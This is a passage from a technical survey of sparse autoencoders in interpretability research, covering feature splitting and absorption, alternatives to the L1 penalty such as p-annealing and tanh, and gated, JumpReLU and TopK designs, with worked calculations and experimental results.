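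In the first version, the shape and the color always had equal strength. Of the five autoencoders shown for one setting, only one found any of the original features. The others learned directions between the axes, each representing a shape and a color together. This is weak evidence of a fault. A reader pointed out that the vectors in this dataset all lie on the two diagonals, so a latent for each combination describes them better, and the researcher who replied agreed.

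In the second version, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, so the vectors filled a square, but the autoencoders still learned the diagonals at almost every setting. A few learned the original features when the learning rate was high and the penalty weak, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss by learning combinations of them.

Suppose a vector has a shape of strength x and a color of strength y. If the autoencoder reproduces it with the original features, the L1 penalty is x + y, which averages 1. If it uses the diagonals, which combine shape and color, the penalty is √2 times the larger of x and y, which averages 0.943, or about 6% less.

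This preference is specific to L1. Almost every vector in the square needs two active latents with either set of directions, so a penalty on the number of active latents would favor neither set. TopK would also favor neither if it allowed two active latents. If it allowed only one, it would favor the diagonals, because they leave an average squared error of 0.083, compared with 0.167 for the other set.

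In a filled square, a point's horizontal and vertical positions are statistically independent, but its positions along the two diagonals are not. The training data therefore contain some information about the original axes, although another reader argued that they contained none and that the autoencoder had therefore succeeded. The L1 penalty, however, does not reward independence.

In a third version, three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. More autoencoders then learned the original features, but some still learned combinations. With four latents, the average L1 penalty is 0.625 for the original features and 0.766 for the diagonals, so the remaining failures probably come from training runs that got stuck at a solution with a higher penalty.

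None of this shows that autoencoders learn *too many* latents, because the dictionary was the right size and four combinations replaced four features. In the third version, training would favor a surplus if the dictionary had room for it, since eight latents, one for each feature and each combination, would lower the loss to 0.576.

### A two-valued property in many pieces

Makelov and colleagues found a clearer surplus in GPT-2 Small. In the sentences about Mary and John described earlier, the indirect object can come before or after the subject. The attention head they studied represents which of these two orders a sentence uses, along with the two names.

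Two vectors are enough to describe the order. Makelov and colleagues computed one for each order by averaging activations, as they had done for the names. In each part of the circuit where they tested the order, they replaced one vector with the other. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when it was given activations from a sentence in the other order.

The L1 autoencoders usually divided the order among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same order. These sets mostly did not overlap, and none had a clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. The autoencoders also missed most of the subject names, which these latents could have represented instead.

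The pieces may result from accidents of training. To test this, Makelov and colleagues compared autoencoders trained from different random starting points and on different datasets. They found that the latents for the order were more similar than chance would predict, and concluded that overfitting was not the only cause. But this is weak evidence, because any two latents for the same order should be somewhat similar. Both contain the direction that represents the order, even if they divide the sentences in unrelated ways.

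### The two-Gaussian model

Makelov and colleagues then asked whether over-splitting could occur in data with only two groups. A reader of the 2022 toy experiments had suggested a similar test with a dozen groups to see whether autoencoders learn features that aren't in the data.

Each input has 100 dimensions and belongs to one of two equally likely groups. Inputs in one group are a fixed vector of length 2 plus noise, and inputs in the other are the negative of that vector plus noise. The noise is normally distributed with variance 1 in every dimension. An input's group can be identified correctly about 98% of the time from its position along the fixed vector.

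The ideal autoencoder for this data would have two latents, one for each group. Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders with only two latents, and these learned approximately this solution when the L1 coefficient was between 1 and 3. With higher coefficients, the latents often stopped activating, and with lower coefficients, both were often active on almost every input.

They then compared the best possible version of this ideal with an untrained autoencoder of 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder rows at random from the same distribution as the data, scaled them down, and used the same directions for the decoder. Every latent had the same negative bias, so it activated only on inputs fairly close to its direction. They adjusted the scale of the rows for each L1 coefficient.

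The random autoencoder had a lower total loss at every coefficient Makelov and colleagues compared, up to about 7. Above that, the ideal autoencoder was active on fewer than 2% of inputs. The claim that this holds for *any* coefficient was therefore tested on a fine grid of values but not proved. More training data would not remove the advantage, because the random directions do not depend on a training set. Makelov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with many latents on this data, and these autoencoders reliably learned to use many of their latents.

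The size of the noise explains this result. The average squared length of an input is 104, and the direction that separates the groups accounts for only 5 of this. The other 99 is noise, which the ideal autoencoder cannot reproduce. A random column usually does no better, but among 1,000 of them there is nearly always one that points unusually close to the input.

On a typical input, the column for the correct group has a dot product of about 2 with the input, while the best of the 1,000 random columns reaches about 3.5. If only that one column is active, at its best strength, the average reduction in loss is roughly as follows:

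| Training method | Two ideal latents | Best of 1,000 random latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 coefficient of 2 | 1.9 | 6 |
| L1 coefficient of 6 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| No penalty, one active latent allowed | 5 | 12 |

The last row describes TopK with k = 1, which Makelov and colleagues did not test. It suggests that this kind of over-splitting is not specific to L1. Any method with spare latents can reduce its error by using them to approximate noise.

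The extra latents are surplus if the noise is meaningless, because two latents are then the right number. But in a language model, the variation around a two-valued property also includes names, grammar and everything else the model represents at that point, and a good dictionary should describe much of it. The toy model shows that using many latents can lower the loss even when the data has only two groups, but it doesn't establish that the pieces found in GPT-2 Small are noise.

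### Splitting in language models

In language models, feature splitting is easier to observe than a surplus of features, because it only requires comparing dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues found splitting in their L1 autoencoders, including in the latents for base64 and "the" described earlier.

*A is for Absorption* measured splitting using the first letter of a token, a property whose correct value is known. It studied autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the language model Gemma 2 2B. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

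To detect splitting, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize a first letter from the activations of one latent, then two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split. In one dictionary, a second latent raised the score for L by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. One of the two latents responded to lowercase "l" and the other to uppercase "L".

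These pieces have clear meanings, unlike those in GPT-2 Small. A researcher who wants to find all tokens beginning with L can combine the two pieces, while one who cares about capital letters may prefer to keep them separate. Splitting was more common in autoencoders with fewer active latents per token. Gemma Scope has no L1 penalty, so splitting seems to depend more on the pressure toward sparsity than on how that pressure is applied.

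### Absorption in hundreds of autoencoders

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent looks correct on most examples. One Gemma Scope latent detected tokens that begin with S with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on the token "short", even though a linear classifier trained on the model's activations correctly classified it as beginning with S. A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

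The "short" latent's decoder column had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active as the general latent usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Turning it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its decoder column. The "short" latent had therefore taken over information that the model was using to spell the word.

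The researchers used this test to calculate an absorption rate. They examined tokens that the linear classifier recognized correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter activated. They counted a case of absorption if turning off one latent hurt the model's answer much more than turning off any other, and that latent's column pointed slightly toward the letter's direction. The rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the classifier recognized.

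They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent is still weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer.

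The researchers also trained L1 autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on the Llama model. Both types showed absorption. There were too few autoencoders to establish which type is worse affected, but the results rule out the L1 penalty as the only cause.

Toy experiments confirm that the cause is one feature implying another. The researchers trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, it learned each one perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only with the first, changing nothing else. The first latent stopped activating when both features were present, and the second latent came to represent both. The other two latents were unaffected. The same error occurred in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 features without an L1 penalty.

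Absorption can also occur when the relationship has exceptions. In one test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. In a similar experiment, quadrupling the L1 penalty turned partial absorption into complete absorption. The penalty therefore affects how severe absorption is, though it is not the only possible cause.

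As in the model with shapes and colors, these toy autoencoders had no surplus latents. In a language model, absorption still makes the dictionary harder to use, because finding all the tokens that begin with S requires checking the general latent and every latent that has absorbed part of its role.

### Breaking latents into simpler ones

If a latent represents a combination of features, its decoder column should be close to a sum of simpler directions. Bussmann and colleagues tested this by training a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first. *A is for Absorption* cites their example of a latent for "Einstein", which the second autoencoder divided into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

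Absorption would produce the last part of this result. If a latent for "Einstein" had taken over the role of a general latent for the letter E, it would contain that letter's direction. The result also fits Till's explanation of splitting. In the earlier example with 100 words and ten topics, a second autoencoder could describe the 1,000 columns for word-topic combinations with only 110 directions, one for each word and each topic.

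But a column that can be divided is not necessarily surplus. A language model could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction resembles those for German people and physicists because the model uses all three in similar contexts. The second autoencoder is also trained to be sparse, so the parts it finds may be combinations too. The experiment shows that many latents may not be basic units, but not which units the language model uses.

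### Is there a right number of features?

Makelov and colleagues caution that over-splitting does not necessarily mean an autoencoder has failed. Word order matters to a person reading the sentence, but it may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's activations. They also point out that very different dictionaries can be useful, such as one in which each latent stands for two names and each name activates two latents. Such a dictionary would need no more latents than names, and changing two or more latents could still replace one name with another. They think their autoencoders learned something closer to this than to one latent per name.

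Sharkey's standard, description length, is one way to choose between dictionaries. Each sentence used by Makelov and colleagues contains two of 216 names in one of two orders. A dictionary with a latent for each name in each role and for each order needs 434 latents, three of which are active on any sentence. Another dictionary could have one latent for each of the 92,880 combinations, with only one active at a time.

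The second dictionary is sparser, but specifying which latents are active takes about 16.5 bits with either, because both convey the same information. With 64 numbers per column, the first dictionary contains about 28,000 numbers and the second almost 6 million, so the first is much shorter overall. With the first, a researcher can also change one name without replacing the entire description, an ability Makelov and colleagues consider essential.

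The same standard can sometimes justify a latent for a combination of features. Suppose two features each occur in 1% of inputs and occur together in 0.5%, which is 50 times as often as chance would predict. A separate latent for the pair saves roughly 5.6 bits each time they occur together. If its column takes 1,024 bits to store, the total saving exceeds the storage after about 180 occurrences. A latent for a combination of independent features saves nothing, although it may still lower the L1 penalty. By this measure, some of the finer latents in a large dictionary are useful and others are surplus, and the best number of latents depends on how much data the dictionary describes.

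Readers of Sharkey's agenda questioned whether this standard is precise enough to use. One asked for a formal definition of description length under which sparse autoencoders give short descriptions, and Sharkey acknowledged not having one. The calculation above avoids this problem only because the names and orders are known in advance.

Nobody knows the correct number of features for a language model. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried to estimate it in 2022 by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In their toy data, a dictionary agreed best with larger ones when it had the right number of latents. In a six-layer language model, they found no clear peak in agreement, and the average similarity never exceeded about 0.4. Even a dictionary of 102,400 latents had no dead latents. They considered this very tentative evidence for more than 100,000 features, but also suspected they had trained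 on too little data. Latents that represent combinations of features could produce the same pattern, since a larger dictionary would always have more combinations to represent.

The best level of detail may also differ between features. *A is for Absorption* found that, in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the latents for many letters were most accurate with about 30 to 50 active latents per token, while the latents for rare letters such as Z were most accurate in the sparsest autoencoders.

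## Replacing L1 with penalties that spare large activations

Since 2024, researchers have tried replacing the L1 penalty with functions that flatten out as activations grow, so they penalize a strongly active latent only slightly more than a moderately active one. These functions reduce shrinkage, but they make training harder, and they discourage some kinds of surplus latents while encouraging others.

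### Shrinkage depends on the slope

Suppose that each latent adds c·φ(f) to the loss instead of c·f, where φ is some increasing function of the activation f. If φ′ is the slope of φ, the argument used for L1 shows that an active latent for a single feature of strength g settles where

g − f = (cd/2) φ′(f)

The shortfall is proportional to the slope of the penalty at the latent's own activation. L1 has a slope of 1 everywhere, which gives the constant shortfall derived earlier. A power f^p with p below 1 has a slope of p·f^(p−1), which falls as f grows. For the square root, this slope is 1/(2√f). The function tanh f rises at first like L1 and then levels off at 1, with a slope of 1 − tanh² f. The function f/(f + ε) rises from 0 to nearly 1 over a range set by the small constant ε. Its sum over all latents is a smoothed count of the active ones.

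The table uses the same values as before (c = 0.002 and d = 512, so cd/2 = 0.512). The cutoff is the strength below which the best activation is zero.

| Penalty | Cutoff | Strength 0.6 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (L1) | 0.512 | 0.088 | 0.488 | 1.488 | 9.488 |
| √f | 0.960 | 0 | 0.692 | 1.810 | 9.919 |
| f^0.2 | 1.007 | 0 | 0 | 1.940 | 9.984 |
| tanh f | 0.512 | 0.092 | 0.659 | 1.961 | 10.000 |
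| f/(f + 0.2) | 0.912 | 0 | 0.918 | 1.978 | 9.999 |

The square-root penalty reduces the shortfall of a feature of strength 2 from 0.512 to 0.19. But it sets a feature of strength 0.6 to zero, while L1 keeps it at 0.088, because the penalty on an activation that small is 0.297c under the square root and only 0.088c under L1. The best activation also jumps from 0 to 0.64 as a feature's strength passes 0.96, much as in hard thresholding, instead of rising smoothly from zero as it does under L1.

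A smaller coefficient recovers the weak features. With c at about 0.00078, the square-root penalty has the same cutoff as L1 in the table, and a feature of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.93. A fair comparison therefore uses autoencoders with similar numbers of active latents, and most of the experiments below try to do this.

These penalties also handle rare features better than the adaptive weights described earlier, which depend on a latent's average activation. The square-root penalty depends only on the current input, so a feature of strength 10 keeps 9.919 of it no matter how rarely the feature occurs.

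### Steep slopes and local minima

The slope of the square root grows without limit as f approaches zero. It is 5 at an activation of 0.01 and 50 at 0.0001. Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature of strength 2 but has an activation of only 0.01. Raising the activation would reduce the error at a rate of 0.0078 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.01, so training turns the latent off. Under L1, the penalty would increase at a rate of only 0.002, so training would raise the activation instead. With the square root, training raises the activation only if it is already above about 0.017.

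Training can therefore get stuck at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. If several strong features have perpendicular columns, each of their latents can settle either at zero or near its proper value, which gives 2ⁿ local minima for n features. Steep slopes also produce large gradients for barely active latents, so a single training step can kill a latent.

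Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* for a simplified autoencoder with known perpendicular decoder directions. For some inputs, its loss has 2ᵈ local minima, where d is the number of latents. Their theorem covers L1 as well as steeper penalties because they let the decoder columns change length and penalise the squared length. A latent that has to contribute an amount u to one input can then split it between its activation and its column length. The smallest total penalty for that contribution is proportional to u^(2/3), so L1 acts like a penalty with a power below 1. With columns of fixed length, L1 does not create multiple local minima.

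Tanh and the smoothed count have a finite slope at zero, so a strong enough feature can always activate its latent, but these penalties depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation moves the activations to a different part of the tanh curve, whereas it only multiplies a power penalty by a constant, which a change in c can cancel.

### Effects on surplus features

L1 penalizes two half-strength copies of a latent as much as one full-strength latent. A penalty that raises activations to a power p below 1 penalizes the two copies 2^(1−p) times as much as the single latent, so training favors merging them. But this also makes a composed latent more attractive, because replacing two moderate activations with one larger one now reduces the penalty more. The table shows how several of the changes discussed earlier affect the penalty, assuming exact reconstruction.

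| Change | L1 | √f | f^0.2 | Number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a feature between two copies | 0% | +41% | +74% | +100% |
| Use a composed latent for two features of equal strength | −29% | −41% | −46% | −50% |
| Use a composed latent for features of strengths 2 and 1 | −20% | −9% | −4% | 0% |
| Use diagonals for shapes and colors of varying strength | −6% | −5% | −3% | 0% |

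In the third row, two latents remain active, as in the earlier example with these strengths, so the saving shrinks as the penalty approaches a count of active latents. Lower powers therefore favor composed latents when features occur in fixed proportions and discourage them when the features' strengths vary independently.

The incentive for absorption also changes. When a specific latent starts to replace a general one, the penalty initially falls at a rate of p, so a power of 0.2 gives a fifth of the incentive that L1 gives. But the slope becomes steeper as the general latent's activation approaches zero, so absorption that is mostly complete is more likely to finish.

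These penalties, like a direct count of active latents, do not discourage copies of a latent that activate on different inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found such near-copies in trained autoencoders and called the pattern feature sharding. In a TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder columns had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in a sample where they activated 316 and 57 times, they activated together only 7 times. Adding either column to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output.

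### The first experiments

In 2024, researchers used a square-root penalty to train autoencoders on activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They had noticed that weak latent activations were often hard to interpret. One latent, for example, responded strongly to apostrophes and weakly to many unrelated tokens. The new autoencoders damaged the language model's predictions less than L1 autoencoders with similar numbers of active latents. The length of the reconstructions improved most clearly, as the slope rule predicts, and the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

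At around 15 active latents per token, however, the square root penalty did worse than L1. More latents also activated on fewer than one token in 100,000. Both problems could come from the penalty's steep slope near zero, which matters most when the coefficient is large. A power of 1/4 gave worse results than the square root.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin from the AI company's interpretability team, describes a similar attempt with the penalty (A/B)·tanh(Bf). Its slope at zero is A, so it penalizes a barely active latent as L1 would, and B sets how soon it levels off. The tanh autoencoders recovered more of the layer's contribution at the same L0, often much more, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents were active on a large share of inputs, in some cases over 10%.

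One explanation is that L1 suppresses frequent latents by penalizing their strong activations, which tanh barely penalizes. The team doubted the simplest version of this idea because, if it were true, a large enough tanh penalty should have removed the frequent latents, but it did not. Varying A and B and changing the architecture did not help either, so they set the method aside.

Anthropic later reported that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce latents that activate frequently. These latents were a problem when L0, the number of latents active per input, was high. At low L0, the methods' latents were at least as good as those of standard autoencoders, and the methods could reach a lower L0 for the same error. The tanh autoencoders might therefore have looked better at a lower L0, although the team did not see this when they first increased the penalty.

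Another researcher trained five autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 Small, using the smoothed count f/(f + 0.2) as the penalty. To prevent dead latents, the loss also penalised any latent active on fewer than one token in 100,000. One of the five had 6% fewer active latents than an existing L1 autoencoder and a 30% lower squared error.

The improvement required both the smoothed count and the term for rare latents. Without the term for rare latents, half or more of the latents died and the error was several times as high, about as bad as with L1 alone. With that term and an ordinary L1 penalty, the error was similar to that of the new autoencoders, but about twice as many latents were active. The new autoencoders also had frequent latents, and in one of them, seven latents were active on more than a fifth of tokens. Several of the frequent latents tracked a token's position in the text,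 and others responded to short prepositions or to the tokens after a line break. The researcher thought these interpretations were reasonable but suspected that some of the latents were at least somewhat polysemantic.

A third experiment used a small language model trained on Othello moves, where the board state provides known properties to look for. The researcher counted how many of 180 properties, such as "this square holds an enemy piece", had a latent that detected them with an AUROC above 0.9. This means that the latent ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it more than 90% of the time.

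| Method | Properties detected |
|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 |
| L1 | 29 |
| Smoothed count | 38 |
| Leaky top-k | 45 |

The smoothed count in this experiment was an S-shaped curve, and leaky top-k keeps the k largest activations and scales the others to near zero. Autoencoders trained with two other penalties found 21 and 28 properties, no better than L1. An earlier L1 autoencoder had found 33, so differences of a few properties may be noise. The autoencoders also differed greatly in sparsity. The best one with a smoothed count was hardly sparse, with almost a third of its latents above 1 on a typical input. The researcher tuned each method only lightly and presented the results as a guide to which methods deserved further study.

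### Lowering the power during training

In his April 2024 agenda, Sharkey drew on work with Wright to suggest a penalty that raises activations to a power p between 0 and 1. He expected it to need fewer latents than L1 for the same reconstruction error, but said the results might be mixed. In early experiments, a low p made training more likely to get stuck in local minima.

Karvonen and colleagues dealt with this by starting from L1 and gradually lowering the power p, which they call p-annealing. They kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then reduced it steadily to 0.2 by the end of training. The autoencoder first reaches roughly the right solution with a penalty that is easy to optimise, then refines it as p falls.

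The coefficient has to change along with p. Suppose that 40 latents are active, each at 0.1. The sum of f^p is 4 when p = 1 and 25.2 when p = 0.2, so a coefficient suited to the end of training would be about six times too weak at the start. After each change in p, Karvonen and colleagues multiply the coefficient by

(sum of f^p over recent inputs, with the old p) / (the same sum with the new p)

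This keeps the total penalty about constant while its slope falls. If all active latents have the same activation, lowering p to 0.2 in this way reduces the slope for each one to a fifth of its original value.

On the chess and Othello models, p-annealing consistently beat a constant L1 penalty. It reduced shrinkage about as much as gated autoencoders did, measured by relative reconstruction bias. It also matched them on coverage, which is the average F1 score of the best latent for each property of the board, such as a knight on f3. Gated autoencoders sometimes preserved the chess model's predictions better, but they need 50% more computation for each input. Running a p-annealed autoencoder takes the same computation as running an L1 autoencoder, because only the training loss differs.

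Rajamanoharan has said that the gated autoencoder team also tried an alternative penalty on ordinary autoencoders. The penalty reduced shrinkage and improved the language model's predictions at low L0, but the team moved on to the gated design without testing whether the latents were interpretable.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

In later comparisons, p-annealing improves on L1, but its rank against other methods varies. For *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven methods. Among autoencoders with 65,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, p-annealing ranked sixth at preserving the language model's predictions when fewer than 100 latents were active per token, ahead of only L1. With 100 to 500 active latents, the other five methods performed about equally well, while p-annealing and L1 still lagged behind.

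P-annealing did better on absorption. It consistently beat gated autoencoders, and L1 was the worst of the seven. This is surprising if only the final reduction in the penalty matters, since complete absorption reduces it more under a low power than under L1. A low power gives a weaker incentive to begin absorbing, which may explain the result. However, p-annealed autoencoders start training under L1, so some absorption could already have started by the time p falls.

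Zhang and Wang's evaluation of more than 600 autoencoders is the most favorable to p-annealing. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a language model then used the description to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Zhang and Wang divided the latents into quarters according to their share of the total activation:

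| Method | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 60.5% | 60.8% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| p-annealing | 67.1% | 67.4% | 71.0% | 72.3% |

P-annealing scored highest of the seven methods in every quarter. The penalty may not be the only reason, because the methods differed widely in sparsity. One collection of JumpReLU autoencoders had a median of 691 active latents. Even with p-annealing, the latents that contributed most were the hardest to describe.

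Dead latents remain a weakness. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that about 27% of latents were dead in p-annealed autoencoders for Pythia-160M, compared with about 20% in standard L1 autoencoders of the same size. When the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column was constrained to equal 1, almost no latents died and reconstruction usually improved. A low power therefore doesn't make these dead latents unavoidable.

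Other penalties that flatten out do not always give sparser results than L1. Lu and colleagues compared L1 with log(f + ε), whose slope is 1/(f + ε). On activations from a Pythia model, the log penalty gave an average of 58.2 active latents per input, against 38.2 for L1, and only slightly lower error. On text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages, the log penalty gave fewer active latents (56.0 against 61.9) but slightly higher error.

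### The return of tanh

Anthropic went back to the tanh penalty a year after abandoning it. Its *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines the penalty with the learned thresholds of JumpReLU. The penalty on each latent is tanh(4f), where f is the latent's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder column. The slope is about 3.4 at f = 0.1 and 0.005 at f = 1, so the penalty pushes weak activations strongly toward zero but hardly shrinks strong ones.

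The penalty coefficient rises steadily from zero throughout training, so latents can find useful directions before the penalty becomes strong. A small extra loss also pushes inactive latents back toward their thresholds, which the team found extremely helpful against dead latents. The team also rescales the activations to a standard average length so that the same settings work for models of different sizes.

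Other researchers have since used this recipe for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the same tanh(4f) penalty and raises its coefficient from 0 to 10 during training. The *CLT-Forge* (2026) software library applies a tanh penalty to cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent in one layer can help predict the outputs of several later layers. The recipe's popularity is limited evidence for tanh itself, because Anthropic did not test most of the recipe's components separately or report whether the latents that activated very often in 2024 came back.

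## Separating whether a feature is present from how strong it is

The penalties in the previous section still act on a latent's strength, although they spare strong latents. Another group of methods uses the pressure toward sparsity only to decide which latents are active, and lets the reconstruction error determine their strengths. These methods aim for hard thresholding instead of soft thresholding.

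An ordinary ReLU encoder cannot separate the two decisions, because its bias affects both. Suppose a dictionary has four perpendicular columns, and the encoder's readings for one input, before any bias, are 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.3. The input contains the first three features at those strengths. The fourth feature is absent, and its reading comes from interference. The table shows the activations under three methods, with the L1 bias taken from the earlier derivation:

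| Method | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 (feature absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, bias of −0.512 | 1.488 | 0.488 | 0.088 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 0.512 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

JumpReLU sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK also doesn't change the readings it keeps, but it drops a real feature when k is 2 and includes the interference when k is 4.

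Removing the L1 penalty would not fully solve the problem for ReLU. If every latent has the same bias and encoder row length, silencing the fourth latent requires a bias of −0.3 or lower, which also weakens the other three. A longer encoder row can correct for this at only one feature strength. If the row is 18% longer and the cutoff stays at 0.3, a feature of strength 2 gets the right activation, but one of strength 1 gets 0.82 and one of strength 10 gets 11.4.

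### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced gated autoencoders in April 2024. The encoder computes two values for each latent:

gate: π = w_gate · (x − b_d) + b_gate

magnitude: m = ReLU(w_mag · (x − b_d) + b_mag)

The latent's activation is m if π is positive and zero otherwise. The two encoder rows share a direction because w_mag is w_gate multiplied by a learned positive factor, exp(r). Each latent therefore needs only two more parameters than in an ordinary autoencoder, r and a second bias.

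Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − y‖² + c · (sum of ReLU(π)) + ‖x − y_gate‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the gates alone. In the third, y_gate is the reconstruction that the decoder would produce from the positive gate values instead of the activations.

The third term is necessary because a gate is either open or closed. A small change in its bias usually does not change y, so the first term gives no signal for training that bias. If only the L1 penalty acted on the bias, it would fall until the gate closed. The third term counteracts this by rewarding gate values that help to reconstruct the input.

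For a single feature of strength g, the last two terms equal the loss of an ordinary L1 autoencoder. The gate value settles at g − c/2, so the gate opens only if g is above c/2. But the gate value only determines whether the latent is active. The activation is m, which can match g exactly. Setting c = 1.024 gives the JumpReLU row in the table. A gated autoencoder therefore contains an L1 autoencoder that chooses the active latents, so it still drops features weaker than c/2.

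The third term does not train the decoder, so the shrunken gate values cannot directly distort the dictionary. Performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term update the decoder, which supports their view that the L1 penalty also harms the directions an autoencoder learns. Giving the gate and the magnitude entirely separate encoder rows made the results slightly worse.

Gated autoencoders removed the shrinkage in a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B, where the relative reconstruction bias γ was close to 1. At every site tested in these two models and Gemma-7B, gated autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions better than L1 autoencoders with the same number of active latents. At many sites, they needed only half as many active latents to do equally well.

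Training a gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation per step because the decoder runs twice. To make the comparison fair, the L1 autoencoders had 50% more latents. After training, the decoder needs to run only once, and the shared rows limit the computation the encoder needs.

Part of the improvement may come from L0 counting weak latents the same as strong ones. In the table, the L1 activation of 0.088 adds as much to L0 as the activation of 1.488 but contributes little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing such weak activations from a trained L1 autoencoder might close some of the gap.

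Gated latents were about as easy to interpret as those from the older method. Raters judged whether 342 latents from the two larger models were interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which method had produced each one. With answers scored from 0 to 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26).

### JumpReLU and ProLU

A gated autoencoder with shared rows is mathematically equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU activation. Its threshold is b_mag − exp(r) · b_gate, which is 0.512 in the example. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed training this threshold directly, without a separate gate or an auxiliary loss. Each latent has its own threshold θ, and the loss is

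loss = ‖x − y‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

This penalty is the count that researchers had avoided because it has no useful slope. On a single input, moving θ slightly usually changes nothing. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly, because a small rise in θ turns the latent off on the few inputs whose readings were just above it. Each of these inputs saves λ but loses the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The slope of the average loss is therefore

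(average error reduction at the threshold − λ) × (density of readings at the threshold)

The threshold θ rises if the latent's weakest activations reduce the squared error by less than λ, and falls if they reduce it by more. An accurate activation at the threshold reduces the squared error by θ², so the threshold settles at √λ, which is the 0.512 in the table when λ = 0.262.

A less reliable latent should get a higher threshold. Suppose its feature is present on only three-quarters of the inputs with readings near θ, and activating the latent on the rest adds an error of θ². The average benefit is then θ²/2, so the threshold rises to √(2λ), or 0.724.

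Training estimates this slope from inputs whose readings fall inside a narrow window around the threshold. This is a form of straight-through estimation, which substitutes an approximate gradient where the true one is zero or undefined. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001 after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1.

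In this method, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder rows, biases and decoder learn from the reconstruction error alone, so the penalty does not train them to make active latents weaker.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with gated and TopK autoencoders on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than gated autoencoders did and at least as well as TopK. Few latents died, even without resampling. Human raters found latents from all three methods similarly interpretable.

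JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that removing them could reduce JumpReLU's advantage over gated autoencoders.

Glen Taggart's April 2024 post *ProLU* describes a closely related activation function that also passes a reading through unchanged once it exceeds a learned threshold. Taggart wanted to solve the problem in the example above, that a ReLU latent with a nonzero bias can be accurate at only one strength. A commenter pointed out that a similar function dates from a 2014 paper on autoencoders without biases.

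ProLU removes the subtraction caused by the bias, but it keeps the L1 penalty on the activations. If a feature always has strength 2 and the penalty lowers the best activation to 1.488, training can still reach that value by shortening the encoder row. Even so, ProLU gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's predictions than ReLU with either an L1 or a square-root penalty. Taggart suspected that the approximate gradients were partly responsible, because they might happen to push toward fewer active latents. In later tests by Gao and colleagues, ProLU did better than ordinary L1 autoencoders but not better than TopK.

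### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK limits the number of active latents directly, so training can minimize the reconstruction error alone. Makhzani and Frey proposed this design in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. With TopK, researchers can choose L0, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to adjust the coefficient by trial and error until L0 is about right.

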